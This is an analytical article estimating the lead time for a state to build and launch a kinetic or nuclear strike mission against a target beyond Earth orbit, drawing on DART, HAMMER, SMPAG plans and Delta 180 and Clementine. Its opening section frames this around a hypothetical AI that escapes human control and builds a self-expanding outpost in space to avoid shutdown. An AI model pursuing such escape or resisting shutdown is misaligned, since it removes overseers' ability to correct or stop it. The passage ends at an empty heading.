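# How long it would take to mount a military mission beyond Earth orbit from a standing start

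## What a military lead time is and what it is made of

The lead time of a military mission is the time from the decision to strike until the weapon reaches its target. It is short for a missile already in its silo. But no state has publicly acknowledged a weapon built to reach the Moon or an asteroid, so a government that wanted to hit a target there would first have to design and build a spacecraft and find a rocket, then wait for the spacecraft to arrive.

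The question comes up in writing about the risks of advanced AI. In one scenario, an AI system acts against human control and sets up equipment on the Moon or an asteroid, where nobody lives who could switch it off. The equipment mines the ground and builds more equipment. A state on Earth finds out and decides to destroy it. The longer its mission takes to arrive, the more equipment there will be to destroy.

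Nothing of the kind has happened, so the case rests on an argument. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version with four conditions. Several superintelligent AI systems (systems far more capable than people) exist at the same time, some attacking and some defending. The defenders answer to companies, armies or governments that do not settle space. An attacker manages to leave Earth. That attacker can then gather enough material in space to build a decisive weapon, such as a laser with a beam wider than Earth or a space rock steered into the planet. If all four conditions hold, the defenders on Earth seem to lose. The post is labelled a quick draft written after a few hours' thought, and it gives no numerical estimate for any of the conditions. It describes what would follow if they held and does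 not predict that they will.

Under the post, a reader objected that structures in space break easily, so someone on Earth could wreck a giant laser with one fairly cheap projectile. Someone replied that this was true but placed the AI further out, where the same argument would arise again. Neither of them asked how long the projectile would take to get there. If Earth can hit an outpost within weeks, the objection is strong. If it takes five years, the outpost has that long to grow, and what it could do in that time depends on how fast an off-Earth industry can double in size.

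### The vocabulary of a strike mission

A state makes a standing start if it has no strike vehicle built, stored or under development on the day it decides to mount the mission. A strike vehicle is a spacecraft that carries a kinetic mass or an explosive device to a target beyond Earth orbit. Engineers cannot begin building one until they have authority to proceed, meaning formal permission and funding.

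Most of a strike vehicle is ordinary spacecraft. The bus carries the payload and supplies power, steering, propulsion and communications. The simplest design, a kinetic impactor, has hardly any payload and no explosive, since it does its damage by colliding at high speed. The standard example is NASA's DART spacecraft, which rammed the small moon of an asteroid in 2022 to test whether a collision could shift it. The *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018), a draft by the international Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), gives DART a mass of about 500 kg and an impact speed of about 6 km/s. Its impact energy was therefore about 9 billion joules, roughly the energy of two tonnes of TNT.

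On a flyby, a spacecraft passes or hits its target at speed. On a rendezvous, it matches the target's motion and stays with it, which takes a more complex machine. NASA's *Space Mission Options*, a slide set for a 2024 exercise about an invented asteroid, puts the typical time from build to launch at three years for a flyby scout and five for a rendezvous scout. A kinetic impactor flies a flyby path, so the three-year figure is closer to its case. A nuclear device could be delivered by either kind of craft. The NASA exercise put it on a rendezvous craft, while SMPAG notes that an impactor could also deliver one.

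How heavy the strike vehicle can be depends on the rocket and on C3, a measure of the energy the rocket gives a payload beyond what it needs to escape the Earth. C3 is the square of the speed left over after escape, in km²/s². At a C3 of zero the payload only just escapes, at 25 it has 5 km/s left over, and at 100 it has 10 km/s. A given rocket can carry less at a higher C3, so SMPAG wants its members to list each rocket's payload at several C3 values between 0 and 100.

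Asteroids and planets keep moving, so the C3 needed to reach one changes with the date. The launch window is the period in which a given rocket can send a given payload to a given target.

### The formula

With those terms in hand, the lead time T splits up as follows:

**T = D + max(S, P, R) + W + F**

- D is the time it takes to turn the decision to strike into authority to proceed.
- S is the time to design, build and test the spacecraft.
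- P is the time to get the payload ready and certified.
- R is the time to get a rocket.
- W is the wait for a launch window.
- F is the flight.

The middle term is a maximum because one team can build the spacecraft while weapons engineers certify the payload and a launch company prepares the rocket. If these jobs take 36, 24 and 12 months, the mission is ready after 36 months, and having a rocket available immediately would not make it ready any sooner. Project managers call the slowest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, which here is the spacecraft. Spending more to finish the spacecraft in 30 months would save six months. Once the spacecraft takes less than 24 months, the payload becomes the critical path, and speeding up the spacecraft further saves no time. Every month in D, W and F adds to the total, because building cannot start without permission and the spacecraft cannot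 fly until it is built.

The formula slightly underestimates the lead time. The payload has to fit the bus, and the spacecraft has to withstand the vibration of its particular rocket, so a late change of rocket can force a redesign of the spacecraft. Uncertainty also adds time. Suppose each of the three jobs takes either 24 or 36 months, with equal chances and independently of the others. Each averages 30 months, but all three finish in 24 only one time in eight, so the slowest averages 34.5 months and a 30-month plan would be late seven times out of eight.

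W, the wait for a launch, depends on the day when everything else is ready. In NASA's asteroid exercise, development begins on 2 April 2024, so a flyby craft on the standard three-year schedule is ready in April 2027. The next launch on the exercise's list is in September 2027, with arrival in July 2028. The mission therefore takes 51 months, with 36 for the spacecraft, 5 for the wait and 10 for the flight.

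If the spacecraft is finished seven months late, it misses the September 2027 launch. The next launch on the list is in May 2029, on a slower flight that arrives in January 2031. A seven-month delay in the factory therefore delays arrival by thirty months. The list gives only sample dates, and a real planner would look for others in between, but good opportunities to reach that asteroid came only about every two and a half years. Opportunities to reach the Moon recur every month, so missing one causes a much shorter delay.

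### Why the numbers come from asteroid defence

Military planners may have schedules for this sort of mission, but none is public, and the weapons that states are known to be developing are for other targets. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) collects public information, up to 28 February 2026, on 13 countries developing means to attack or disrupt space systems, including the United States, Russia, China and India. It covers five categories: satellites that manoeuvre close to other satellites, missiles that climb directly from the Earth, electronic jamming, lasers and other directed energy, and cyberattack. The foundation's summary describes no weapon built for a target beyond Earth orbit. A survey of public information would miss a secret programme, but a state that had one would not be making a standing start, so its lead time would be shorter.

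The closest comparison with published schedules is planetary defence, the work of finding asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth and preparing to stop them. Its engineers have nearly the same task as someone planning a strike, which is to find a rocket and send a guided spacecraft across deep space to a small body by a deadline. They hold exercises with dated scenarios and have flown a real impactor. Staff from the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos sat on the analysis team for NASA's 2024 exercise. The schedules are more relevant to a strike than the size of the weapons, because a planetary defender has to move or shatter a whole asteroid, while an attacker needs only to wreck the equipment on it.

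The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the advisory group in December 2013. Under SMPAG's terms of reference, the group's purpose is to prepare an international response to a threat from a near-Earth object. Its action plan sets out the steps from the first sighting to the impact. The plan has placeholders for some section numbers, and SMPAG (2023) still listed it as a draft five years later, with an update to follow the group's next exercise. The third column of the table below matches each step to the formula.

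| Step | Duration in the draft plan | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the object and fix its orbit | Months to years | Before the clock starts |
| Study it by telescope | Days to months | Before the clock starts |
| Design and launch a scout | 2–3 years | Before the clock starts |
| Survey it with the scout | Months to 2 years | Before the clock starts |
| Threat passes the threshold, action begins | Indeterminate | D |
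| Design the mission | Months to 1 year | S |
| Approve the funding | Weeks to months | D |
| Build and test the hardware | 1–3 years | S and P |
| Approve the launch | Weeks to months | P |
| Launch and fly to the target | Months to years | W and F |
| Effect of an impact | Nearly instantaneous | None |

If each step waits for the one before, getting from mission design to launch approval takes between somewhat over a year and more than four years, not counting the flight. The plan puts launch approval after the hardware is built, as a careful civil agency would. A government in a hurry could start the approval process on the first day, and it would then add no time unless it took longer than building the spacecraft.

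Two treaties could lengthen the lead time. According to *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020), the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its members from stationing nuclear weapons in space or on celestial bodies, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bars nuclear explosions in space.

The plan has no separate row for the rocket. Instead, it calls for member states to keep an up-to-date inventory of rockets and launch sites, on the view that planners with little warning would depend on what already exists.

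The table is right to list the threshold as "indeterminate". SMPAG suspects that the largest uncertainty in the schedule is societal, not technical, and one small case supports this. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and an estimated size of 40 to 90 metres. SMPAG becomes active when the chance is above 1% and the size is above 50 metres, so the asteroid met the first condition and possibly the second. The group met and judged it too early for immediate action. It met again five days later, when the chance was 1.6%, and judged it premature to recommend specific missions. By the end of February further data had removed the risk. Waiting was sensible, but the case shows that D can take months even when everyone acts reasonably. The first signs of an outpost might be as ambiguous as the early data on the asteroid.

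Planners can reduce the effect of D by starting inexpensive work before the decision is final. *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical exercise that did this. It assumed that designing, building and launching a scout would take at least three years for a flyby, five for a rendezvous, and four for a rendezvous that reused much of an earlier design. The warning came on 1 August 2024, and on 10 October the group recommended that design begin, although the chance of impact was only 10%. Building started a year later, once the impact was certain. The craft launched at the end of September 2027 and passed the asteroid on 12 April 2028, a little over 44 months after the first warning. If the planners had waited for certainty before starting design, the three years needed for a flyby scout would have begun in August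 2025 or later, and the craft would have missed its launch date by most of a year.

### Where the comparison misleads

The asteroid schedules are too short for a strike on an outpost, which, unlike an asteroid, can hide and react. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can predict its position years ahead, which helps a state attack an outpost there. But Earth-based optical telescopes show the asteroid in NASA's exercise as a single point of light, so a state could know exactly where the asteroid is without knowing where on it the machines are, how deep they have dug or whether some have left for another asteroid. It might need to send a scout to find out. By the durations in the draft plan, the scout would take two to three years to launch and up to two more to survey the asteroid, plus the flight, all before the designers of the strike vehicle knew what they were aiming at. An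 outpost run by a capable AI could also use that time to armour itself, spread out or shoot back.

Civil lead times probably overstate military ones because civil agencies accept less risk. They build spacecraft slowly, largely because they test everything and try to avoid failure. Nuth, Barbee and Leung (2018), in *Defending the Earth from Long-Period Comets and Sneaky Asteroids*, estimate that a "high-reliability" interceptor would take about five years to design, build, test and launch. A state at war might accept less reliable spacecraft and send several. The space news outlet Payload reported that AstroForge, a company that hopes to mine asteroids, had spent 12 months and $3.5 million building a spacecraft to inspect one. Its chief executive conceded that the craft had less sophisticated sensors than a NASA craft and took on more risk. The company lost contact with it soon after its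 launch in February 2025.

Losing one scout is weak evidence of how a well-funded military programme would fare. NASA's slides give the three-year and five-year figures but state that nobody knows how much an emergency could shorten them.

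## Designing, building and testing a deep-space interceptor at the normal pace

NASA typically takes three years to get a flyby craft from build to launch. A state making a standing start must also do the work that comes before building, and published schedules differ mostly in how much of that work they count. DART, for example, took three or six years to reach the launch pad, depending on where the count starts.

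### From concept to launch pad

NASA divides a mission into phases lettered A to F, and other space agencies follow much the same sequence.

In Phase A, the concept phase, engineers decide what the mission has to do and choose a design that could do it. They also set the requirements, which for a strike vehicle would cover the target, the speed and mass at impact, the accuracy of the aim and the size of the rocket. These depend on one another. A faster approach often needs a higher launch energy (C3), which means a lighter spacecraft on the same rocket. A team that starts building before working this out could finish a spacecraft that its rocket cannot send to the target.

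In Phase B, preliminary design, the team draws up a design for the whole spacecraft and settles the interfaces between subsystems, such as voltages, connectors and data formats. It also builds and tests prototypes of anything that has never flown. The phase ends with the preliminary design review, in which engineers from outside the project look for reasons the design will not work. Skipping this phase tends to lengthen a project. For example, if two suppliers assume different voltages, one of them may have to start over after both have finished.

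Phase C is final design and fabrication. The team draws every part, goes through a critical design review and then builds the parts. Fixing a mistake before the review means changing the drawings, but fixing it afterwards means replacing hardware, and a new solar array or radiation-resistant computer can take many months to arrive. Teams in a hurry order such parts before the design is final and accept that some will be wrong.

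Phase D ends at launch, and most of it is ATLO (assembly, test and launch operations). Technicians put the spacecraft together, shake it as hard as the rocket will, and run it hot and cold in a vacuum chamber. They rehearse the flight, including possible failures, with the real software. Then they ship the spacecraft to the launch site, fuel it and mount it on the rocket. Extra money probably speeds up this work less than it does the design phases, because there is usually only one spacecraft. It can be in only one chamber at a time, and after a fault the technicians have to open it up, repair it and repeat the tests.

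A government could skip the tests and its spacecraft might still work, but nobody can repair it in deep space. If it fails months into the flight, the government needs another spacecraft, another rocket and another launch window.

Phase E is the flight and Phase F the closing down, which hardly concerns a spacecraft that ends in a crater.

### DART, 2015 to 2022

DART is the only spacecraft that has shifted an asteroid by hitting it, so its schedule is the best available measure of how long an interceptor takes to build. According to *Planetary Defense Spacecraft Missions* (Chabot, 2023), Phase A began in 2015 and Phase B in 2017, followed by the preliminary design review in 2018 and the critical design review in 2019. DART launched on a Falcon 9 in 2021 and hit Dimorphos, the small moon of the asteroid Didymos, on 26 September 2022. The mission cost $327 million, including $67 million for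 the launch. The spacecraft weighed about 580 kg at impact, compared with 500 kg in SMPAG's draft plan.

DART launched about six years after the start of Phase A and hit its target about seven years after it. The launch came about three years after the preliminary design review, which agrees with NASA's typical figure for a flyby craft. Chabot gives only calendar years for most of these steps, so each interval could be off by most of a year. The six-year figure is the relevant one for a state with no design in hand.

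A determined government could probably beat it. Arriving early would not have helped DART, because NASA required the impact to fall in September or October 2022, when Didymos passed close to Earth. The mission also began as half of a joint project with the European Space Agency (ESA), which declined to fund its half in 2016. DART was also cheap, costing $260 million over eight years excluding the launch, or a little over $30 million a year. A state that felt threatened could spend ten times that and run several teams in parallel, though the extra money would speed up design more than testing.

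Some of DART's delays came from choices that a strike planner could make differently. *DART Mission Design and Navigation Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Defense Missions* (Atchison, Bellerose and colleagues, 2023) singles out electric propulsion, which uses solar power to drive a weak but very efficient engine for months at a time. DART's engine needed solar arrays nearly 20 metres from tip to tip. The arrays flexed slowly, so engineers had to tune the steering software to keep thruster firings from setting them swinging. The engine also added to the assembly and test work, and the team called it "an important schedule driver".

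In return, DART could have launched on any date before a final deadline. Had it missed, it could have used its electric engine to try again two and a half years later, which would have been impossible with its ordinary thrusters. In the formula, electric propulsion lengthens S and shortens W. That makes it a poor choice for a target with frequent launch windows, such as the Moon, but it could be a good one for an asteroid that comes within reach only every few years. Atchison and colleagues advise planners not to rule it out.

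Coordinating with the rocket company also took time. Most of this work usually begins after the preliminary design review, when the two sides agree how to exchange data and then start exchanging trajectories. DART went through three such cycles, each taking many months, although other work went on in parallel. Less than a year before launch, managers asked whether DART could fly from Cape Canaveral instead of Vandenberg in California. The teams completed a new cycle in under a month because the interfaces were already in place, though the launch stayed at Vandenberg. Atchison and colleagues recommend standardising these exchanges in advance, which a state could do at little cost long before it had a target.

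Other missions would not be much quicker than DART. A 2022 study for the US planetary-science survey compared 17 designs for planetary-defence missions, and Chabot gives its totals as 90 months for a flyby and 105 for a rendezvous. These cover the whole mission, so the time to launch is shorter.

### HAMMER, an 8-tonne interceptor on paper

A state might want a heavier spacecraft than DART so that it could hit harder. The most detailed public schedule for such a craft comes from *Options and uncertainties in planetary defense* (Barbee, Bruck Syal and colleagues, 2018), a joint study by NASA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of nuclear warheads. The study examines how long it would take to strike an asteroid after deciding to deflect it, using a design called HAMMER (Hypervelocity Asteroid Mitigation Mission for Emergency Response).

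Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center drew up the HAMMER concept in one intensive week, with specialists from the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos. The spacecraft is a little over 5 metres long and can carry either a dead weight or a nuclear device. The team sized it to the heaviest load that a Delta IV Heavy, a large American rocket of the time, could launch at a C3 of about 10. The design came to 8,863 kg, 7 kg under the limit, including a 30% allowance for growth in the weight of the bus. Any growth beyond that would have meant a lighter payload or a bigger rocket, a trade-off that the concept phase is meant to work out.

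The payload would connect to the bus through little more than a power line and a one-way data line, so technicians could install it very late. The bus could then go through most of its tests while weapons engineers were still certifying the device, as the formula assumes.

The test case was Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across. At the study's reference speed of 4.48 km/s, an 8-tonne impactor carries about as much energy as 20 tonnes of TNT, which has almost no effect on Bennu. With launches allowed up to ten years before the predicted collision, pushing Bennu safely aside took 34 to 83 HAMMERs, depending on how much extra push the debris gave. One HAMMER would probably be more than enough against mining equipment on the surface, if it hit.

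Design, development, and assembly, test and launch operations take over 64 months. Checks near Earth take another 2 months before the burn that sends the craft on its way, and the flight takes 25 months. Barbee and colleagues give the total as 89 months, or 7.4 years, but that leaves out the 2 months of checks. Including them brings the total to 91 months, or about 7.6 years.

It is not clear which is right, because the paper gives two lengths for the checks, a week and two months. In its reference mission HAMMER launches on 1 January 2023, spends a week on checks and hits Bennu on 10 January 2025, 740 days after launch. The checks then fit inside the 25 months, and 89 is a fair total. The two-month version has a practical problem that Barbee and colleagues do not discuss. HAMMER carries only 774 kg of propellant, too little to push itself out of Earth orbit, so the rocket's upper stage would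 have to wait in orbit with it for two months. That stage burns liquid hydrogen, which boils away, so the shorter checks look more realistic.

Either way the total is a minimum, because it leaves out the time taken to decide to act (D is zero) and any wait for a launch window. Most trajectories to Bennu arrive at 5 to 6 km/s. Those that arrive at 11 to 12 km/s, with about four times the energy, come up only about every six years. A defender trying to move the asteroid might have to wait for one of these, but an attacker could use a slower one.

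The concept work takes one week and everything after it takes more than five years, which suggests that design is not the hard part. The paper calls this timeline "clearly problematic" for a threat with less warning. Its authors expected that an emergency would justify heavy spending to shorten it, and research into how to do so was still under way.

### Hitting something at several kilometres a second

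Much of the engineering effort goes into the last two hours of the flight. On the approach, the target is a point of light. A craft closing at 4.48 km/s is still 45 km away ten seconds before impact, and from there a 50-metre asteroid looks about an eighth as wide as the full Moon does from Earth. The asteroid fills the camera's view only in the last few seconds.

An interceptor has to steer while its pictures of the target are still poor, because the same correction takes a larger change in speed the closer it gets. A craft that is 1 km off course two hours before impact can correct the error by changing its sideways speed by about 0.14 m/s. The same correction takes 1.7 m/s ten minutes before impact and 100 m/s ten seconds before, which is far beyond ordinary steering thrusters. The guidance system therefore has to rely on the early pictures, and a small error in reading them results in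 a miss.

The spacecraft has to find the target, choose an aim point and fire its thrusters by itself, because radio signals take too long for controllers on Earth to steer it. Engineers have to convince themselves on the ground that it will do all this. HAMMER's designers allowed for a range of up to 2.4 times the Earth–Sun distance, at which a signal takes about 20 minutes each way. By the time a command based on a picture arrived, the craft would have moved more than 10,000 km since taking the picture. DART hit its target when it was unusually near, at 0.07 of the Earth–Sun distance, but even there the round trip took over a minute, in which the craft flew some 430 km.

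Barbee and colleagues tested two guidance laws in simulation. The basic one is proportional navigation, which engineers developed for missiles:

**a = N × v × ω**

Here a is the sideways acceleration the thrusters should produce, v is the closing speed, ω is the rate at which the direction to the target is turning, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two objects are on course to collide and no thrust is needed. Sailors use the same rule to recognize that an approaching ship on a steady bearing is on a collision course. The other law splits the problem into three perpendicular planes, applies proportional navigation in each and combines the results.

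The simulated craft started one day out, slightly off course, and the guidance switched on two hours before the encounter.

| Guidance | Miss distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.763 km |
| Three-plane proportional navigation | 0.682 km |
| Classical proportional navigation | 0.198 km |

Bennu, with a radius of about 250 metres, is big enough for a craft on the best of these courses to hit it, though well off centre. The same craft would miss a 50-metre asteroid by several times its width, and the three-plane version would miss both. According to the paper, results should improve with tuning N and with updating the simulation more often than every half second, during which a craft at 4.48 km/s moves over 2 km. The simulation also made guidance easier by treating both bodies as points and leaving errors in the camera and other sensors for later work. The results are evidence that the guidance laws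 steer the right way, but the final accuracy remained an open question.

DART answered it a few years later by hitting a body only 160 metres wide. The spacecraft turned by firing small thrusters that did not balance each other perfectly, so each burst also nudged it sideways. About two weeks before impact, as Atchison and colleagues recount, the navigators found that the predicted arrival point was drifting. They traced the cause, and the control team uploaded new settings so that the thrusters fired less often. The camera and star trackers also had errors, which the team measured by processing hundreds of thousands of images.

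Fifteen days before impact, DART released a small Italian camera satellite, and the release changed DART's speed by about 2.5 cm/s. Over fifteen days, a change that size can move the arrival point by more than 30 km, twice the error that DART's onboard guidance could accept when it took over. Twelve hours before impact, the navigators had the course to within about 210 metres in one direction and 60 in the other, far better than they needed.

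DART only had to hit Dimorphos somewhere, but a vehicle striking an outpost would have to hit the particular part of the surface where the machines are, which its designers may never have seen in close-up. Targeting is easier on the Moon, where a signal makes the round trip in under three seconds and mapping spacecraft have already photographed the ground.

### Reliability, bought by testing or by numbers

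NASA classifies missions by how much risk of failure it will tolerate. In Class A, the strictest class, which includes the Hubble Space Telescope, engineers take every practical measure to avoid failure. HAMMER's designers held it to a "Class A+" standard because it might carry a nuclear device. After a fault, the spacecraft had to keep working if it was in a critical phase, and otherwise enter a safe state and wait.

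That takes duplicates of the important parts and software that switches between them. Each duplicate adds testing, because engineers have to check the switching as well as the part. Barbee and colleagues estimated that HAMMER had a 98.5% chance of getting through the mission and its rocket a 98% chance of launching it, for a combined chance of 96.5%. The estimate assumed the software and payload would work perfectly, so the real chance would be lower.

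A government in a hurry could get the same odds by sending several rougher craft. If each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 96% with two craft and over 99% with three. Barbee and colleagues made a similar case for sending several HAMMERs, and sketched a campaign of five in which only one had to succeed.

These calculations assume that each craft fails independently, but copies of one design share its flaws. The drift that DART's navigators caught two weeks before impact came from the way the control software fired the thrusters. Five identical craft arriving on the same day would all have had it. Spacing them out would let engineers learn from the first failure, but the rest would arrive later. The paper also warns that building several vehicles takes time, and that nobody had the production lines or launch pads to launch many in quick succession.

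### How often schedules slip

The 64 months are a plan, and spacecraft projects have a reputation for running late, but few of NASA's largest projects have reported new delays in recent annual reviews by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) reports that only two of the 18 projects in development had a new delay in the past year, totalling two months between them. Three had cost overruns, totalling $501.4 million. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that three of 18 projects had slipped the year before. In 2024, GAO found no new delay in 13 of 16 projects.

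Delays accumulate over a project's life, though. The 18 projects under review had a combined delay of 14 years in 2026, up from 13.1 the year before. That averages about nine months each, but a few projects account for most of the delay. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) records a fall in the total from 20.9 to 14.5 years, mainly because NASA's giant new rocket and its ground equipment, each four years late, had entered service and dropped off the list. Cost overruns are similarly concentrated, with three of the 53 projects that GAO has analysed since 2009 accounting for almost half of the total.

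Most projects finish near their promised date, and a few finish years late. HAMMER would use an existing rocket and fairly conventional parts, so it is nearer the projects that finish close to schedule, although nobody has built an 8-tonne impactor or flown a nuclear device on one. A nine-month delay would extend its schedule from 64 months to 73.

These figures leave out some of NASA's delays. GAO measures delay against the date NASA commits to when a project enters development, after the preliminary design, so it doesn't count time lost earlier. NASA also has a reason to choose cautious dates, so meeting them doesn't show that the work is quick. NIK's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), a summary from Poland's state audit office, explains that a federal law requires a new plan and a notice to Congress once a milestone slips six months or development costs grow by 15%.

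Staffing may matter more than any of this. NASA's workforce shrank by over 20% in 2025, which is affecting many projects, according to GAO. An emergency programme would need the same specialists, and training them takes longer than appropriating money.

### Europe and China

Europe's Hera mission has moved at a similar pace to DART. In 2018 ESA selected the probe, which is to rendezvous with Didymos and inspect the damage from DART's impact, for a launch in 2024 and an arrival in 2026. The six years from selection to launch are one more than NASA's typical figure for a rendezvous craft.

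China has been planning its own asteroid impact test since at least 2022, and the dates have kept changing. The national space agency first announced the plan that April (Jones 2022, for the Planetary Society), and SpaceNews reported the versions that followed. In March 2026, Long Lehao, a designer of the Long March rockets, showed a conference a version in which the mission would begin in late 2027 (China in Space, *China's First Asteroid Deflection Test Mission to Begin in Late 2027*). The most recent version comes from a paper by a team under Li Mingtao, the space agency's chief scientist for planetary defence (Ling 2026, *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile*).

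| Date of plan | Launch | Target | Impact speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2025 or 2026 | Not named | Not given | Jones |
| July 2022 | 2026 | 2020 PN1 | Not given | SpaceNews |
| April 2023 | 2025 | 2019 VL5 | 6.4 km/s | SpaceNews |
| July 2024 | 2027 | 2015 XF261 | Not given | SpaceNews |
| March 2026 | December 2027 | 2016 WP8 | About 10 km/s, in April 2029 | China in Space |
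| July 2026 | Not given | 2015 XF261 (possible) | Over 9 km/s, in 2029 or 2030 | Ling |

If the March 2026 dates hold, the launch will come 68 months after the first announcement, and the impact seven years after that announcement. These intervals are close to HAMMER's 64 months and DART's seven years, but the comparison is rough because China has not published when engineers received their funding.

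Whenever the launch slipped, the planners could pick another asteroid that suited the new date, but a strike planner has to reach the particular body the outpost is on.

A strike planner could still borrow one idea from the design. The rocket will carry two spacecraft, an observer and an impactor, on separate paths. Under the March 2026 plan, the observer reaches the asteroid in early 2029 and the impactor follows in April. A state unsure where on an asteroid the machines stood could likewise launch its scout and weapon together, then choose the aim point from the scout's pictures. That would save most of the years that a separate scouting mission adds. The state would still have to design the weapon before seeing the pictures, so this approach would help with aim but not if the target turned out to lie deep underground.

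The December 2027 date may not be firm. ISS Tracker's *China signals new target for 2027 asteroid deflection test* notes that Long's slide was not an official declaration. In July 2026 an unnamed source told Sun (2026), in *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense*, that the project was "only at the simulation and feasibility study stage" and that the target could still change. A December 2027 launch was then 17 months away, and in the 2024 exercise NASA marked a flyby launch 19 months after the start as "aggressive". The date will probably slip again unless China has built more hardware than the source disclosed or the source meant only the study of the target.

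## Crash programmes that used existing hardware

HAMMER's designers allowed 64 months to develop and assemble it. In the mid-1980s an American team went from a request for ideas to a collision in orbit in about a third of that time. It built its interceptor from a fighter aircraft's missile and a spare rocket engine, and used the upper stage of its own rocket as the target.

### Delta 180

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. On 20 November 1984 the SDI office asked the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to define an experiment on destroying a missile while its engines were still burning. Dassoulas and Griffin (1990), the programme manager and the systems engineer, describe what followed in *The Creation of the Delta 180 Program and Its Follow-ons*.

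On 5 September 1986, the Delta 180 mission used a Delta rocket to put two joined craft into an orbit 220 km up. They separated, moved 220 km apart, turned to face each other and fired their engines. They collided at 2.9 km/s, less than three hours after launch.

Accounts of how long this took differ because they count from different dates. The collision came 21½ months after the November request and just under 17 months after the head of the SDI office approved the mission on 12 April 1985. Dassoulas and Griffin count 16 months from the kick-off meeting in mid-May. The Space Review's *Smashing satellites as part of the Delta 180 Strategic Defense Initiative mission* gives "less than 18 months" from programme start to intercept, which fits a start in either April or May. Coughlin, Crawford and colleagues (1992), in *Strategic Defense Initiative*, give 14 months, which was the planned length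 and is also about the time between approval and the shipping of the instruments to Cape Canaveral in June 1986.

The 21½ months are the fairest comparison with a lead time because they include the wait of nearly five months for authority to proceed. The engineers worked out the concept during that wait, so most of D overlapped with the start of S.

The SDI office had asked for a result within two years and warned that it would lose interest if the job grew to 30 months. The team was then asked, "What can you do in a year?" It decided not to fly on the space shuttle, because the safety checks for a crewed vehicle would take too long. It would also use only existing technology and write as little documentation as possible.

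| Part | Where it came from | What engineers had to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket | A Delta left over when NASA moved payloads to the shuttle | Changes after another Delta failed in May 1986 |
| Interceptor's engine | A spare Delta second-stage engine | A new propulsion stage |
| Interceptor's seeker and warhead | The Phoenix, a long-range missile for the F-14 fighter | New nose cover, gyroscopes, software, fuze and warhead |
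| Target | The Delta rocket's own second stage | Longer life, four engine starts, a radar reflector |
| Infrared sensor on the target | The seeker of a Maverick missile | Modifications for space |

Much of the work was still new. Coughlin and colleagues, who worked on the programme, count more than a million lines of new software. They estimate that a programme this complex would normally have taken three to five years and cost $300 to $500 million. Delta 180 cost $150 million, plus $42 million for the rocket according to The Space Review.

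The programme was fast partly because of luck. Inquiries about the larger Atlas and Titan rockets went badly, and the smaller Scout could not lift enough, but two or three Deltas happened to be free. Without one, getting a rocket would probably have determined the schedule.

The team also made the interception easier than a real one. It kept a warhead because it expected a missile's radar to bring the interceptor within about 30 metres of the target. The reflector on the target returned a strong radar echo. Both craft used the same kind of engine, so the interceptor could not outmanoeuvre its target. An interceptor using proportional navigation, the steering rule that HAMMER's designers later simulated, needs about three times the sideways acceleration of a manoeuvring target to catch it. The planners therefore had the two craft meet head-on, and added a coasting period to keep the closing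 speed within what the Phoenix radar could measure.

The interceptor hit its target directly, which was better than planned. But it did not have to search for the target, which had launched on the same rocket and fired its engine on a schedule the same team had written.

Two later missions show how far the team could repeat this speed. Delta 181, which observed rocket exhausts and test objects, launched almost 25 months after its go-ahead in January 1986. For Delta 183, another observation craft, the SDI office wanted a launch within four months, ahead of a summit with the Soviet Union. Conditions were very favourable, since the team had spares from both earlier missions and replaced the usual series of reviews with a single one, which it called the Only Design Review.

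Delta 183 still took more than 13 months. Its designers reworked the mission several times, and then it had to wait for other launches at Cape Canaveral. On 15 March 1989 a computer chip failed during the countdown, which delayed the launch by nine days. A little over a year looks like a practical minimum for a new spacecraft, even one made largely of spares.

### Clementine

Clementine, a small probe, went further, to the Moon. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (BMDO), successor to the SDI office, wanted to test lightweight military sensors in space and planned to use the Moon and a small asteroid, Geographos, as practice targets. According to the paper *Clementine mission 10 year perspective*, BMDO told NASA of the plan in January 1992. The probe launched on 25 January 1994 and entered lunar orbit on 19 February.

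The fullest assessment is *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission* (1997) by COMPLEX, a US National Research Council committee that advised on planetary exploration. The report's *Introduction* gives 22 months from approval to launch and a cost of about $80 million, including the rocket. The *Mission Implementation* chapter also gives a figure of 28 months, because it counts every mission from the start of the budget year in which the mission began.

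Clementine could go this fast because the military had already paid for the difficult parts. Several of its cameras, its star tracker and one of its computers came from flight tests for Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put a swarm of small interceptors in orbit. Its rocket was a refurbished Titan II missile. The sponsor also held only three reviews.

Clementine's main weakness was its software, which was not fully written or tested at launch. The project had also not finished recruiting and training its operations team. The computers crashed repeatedly, and the controllers wore themselves out working around the crashes. The probe mapped the Moon for 71 days, but in May 1994 a software error made it use up all the gas that controlled its orientation, and the project had to cancel the visit to Geographos.

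The asteroid visit would have tested whether a spacecraft could find and track a cold object by itself, as a strike vehicle aimed at an asteroid must. Because the schedule was rushed, the mission did not produce this result, which is the one that matters most here. COMPLEX concluded from what the project's staff told it that six to eight more months would have been realistic, for a total of 28 to 30 months from approval to launch.

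The same chapter shows that ordinary projects were not always much slower. Clementine took 28 months, and by the same count NASA's NEAR probe, built to rendezvous with the asteroid Eros, took 29 and the Mars Pathfinder lander took 39. NASA ran NEAR and Pathfinder in its traditional way. These figures leave out concept work, as does the three-year figure for DART, but they suggest that NASA's usual five years for a rendezvous craft is well above the minimum.

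### LCROSS

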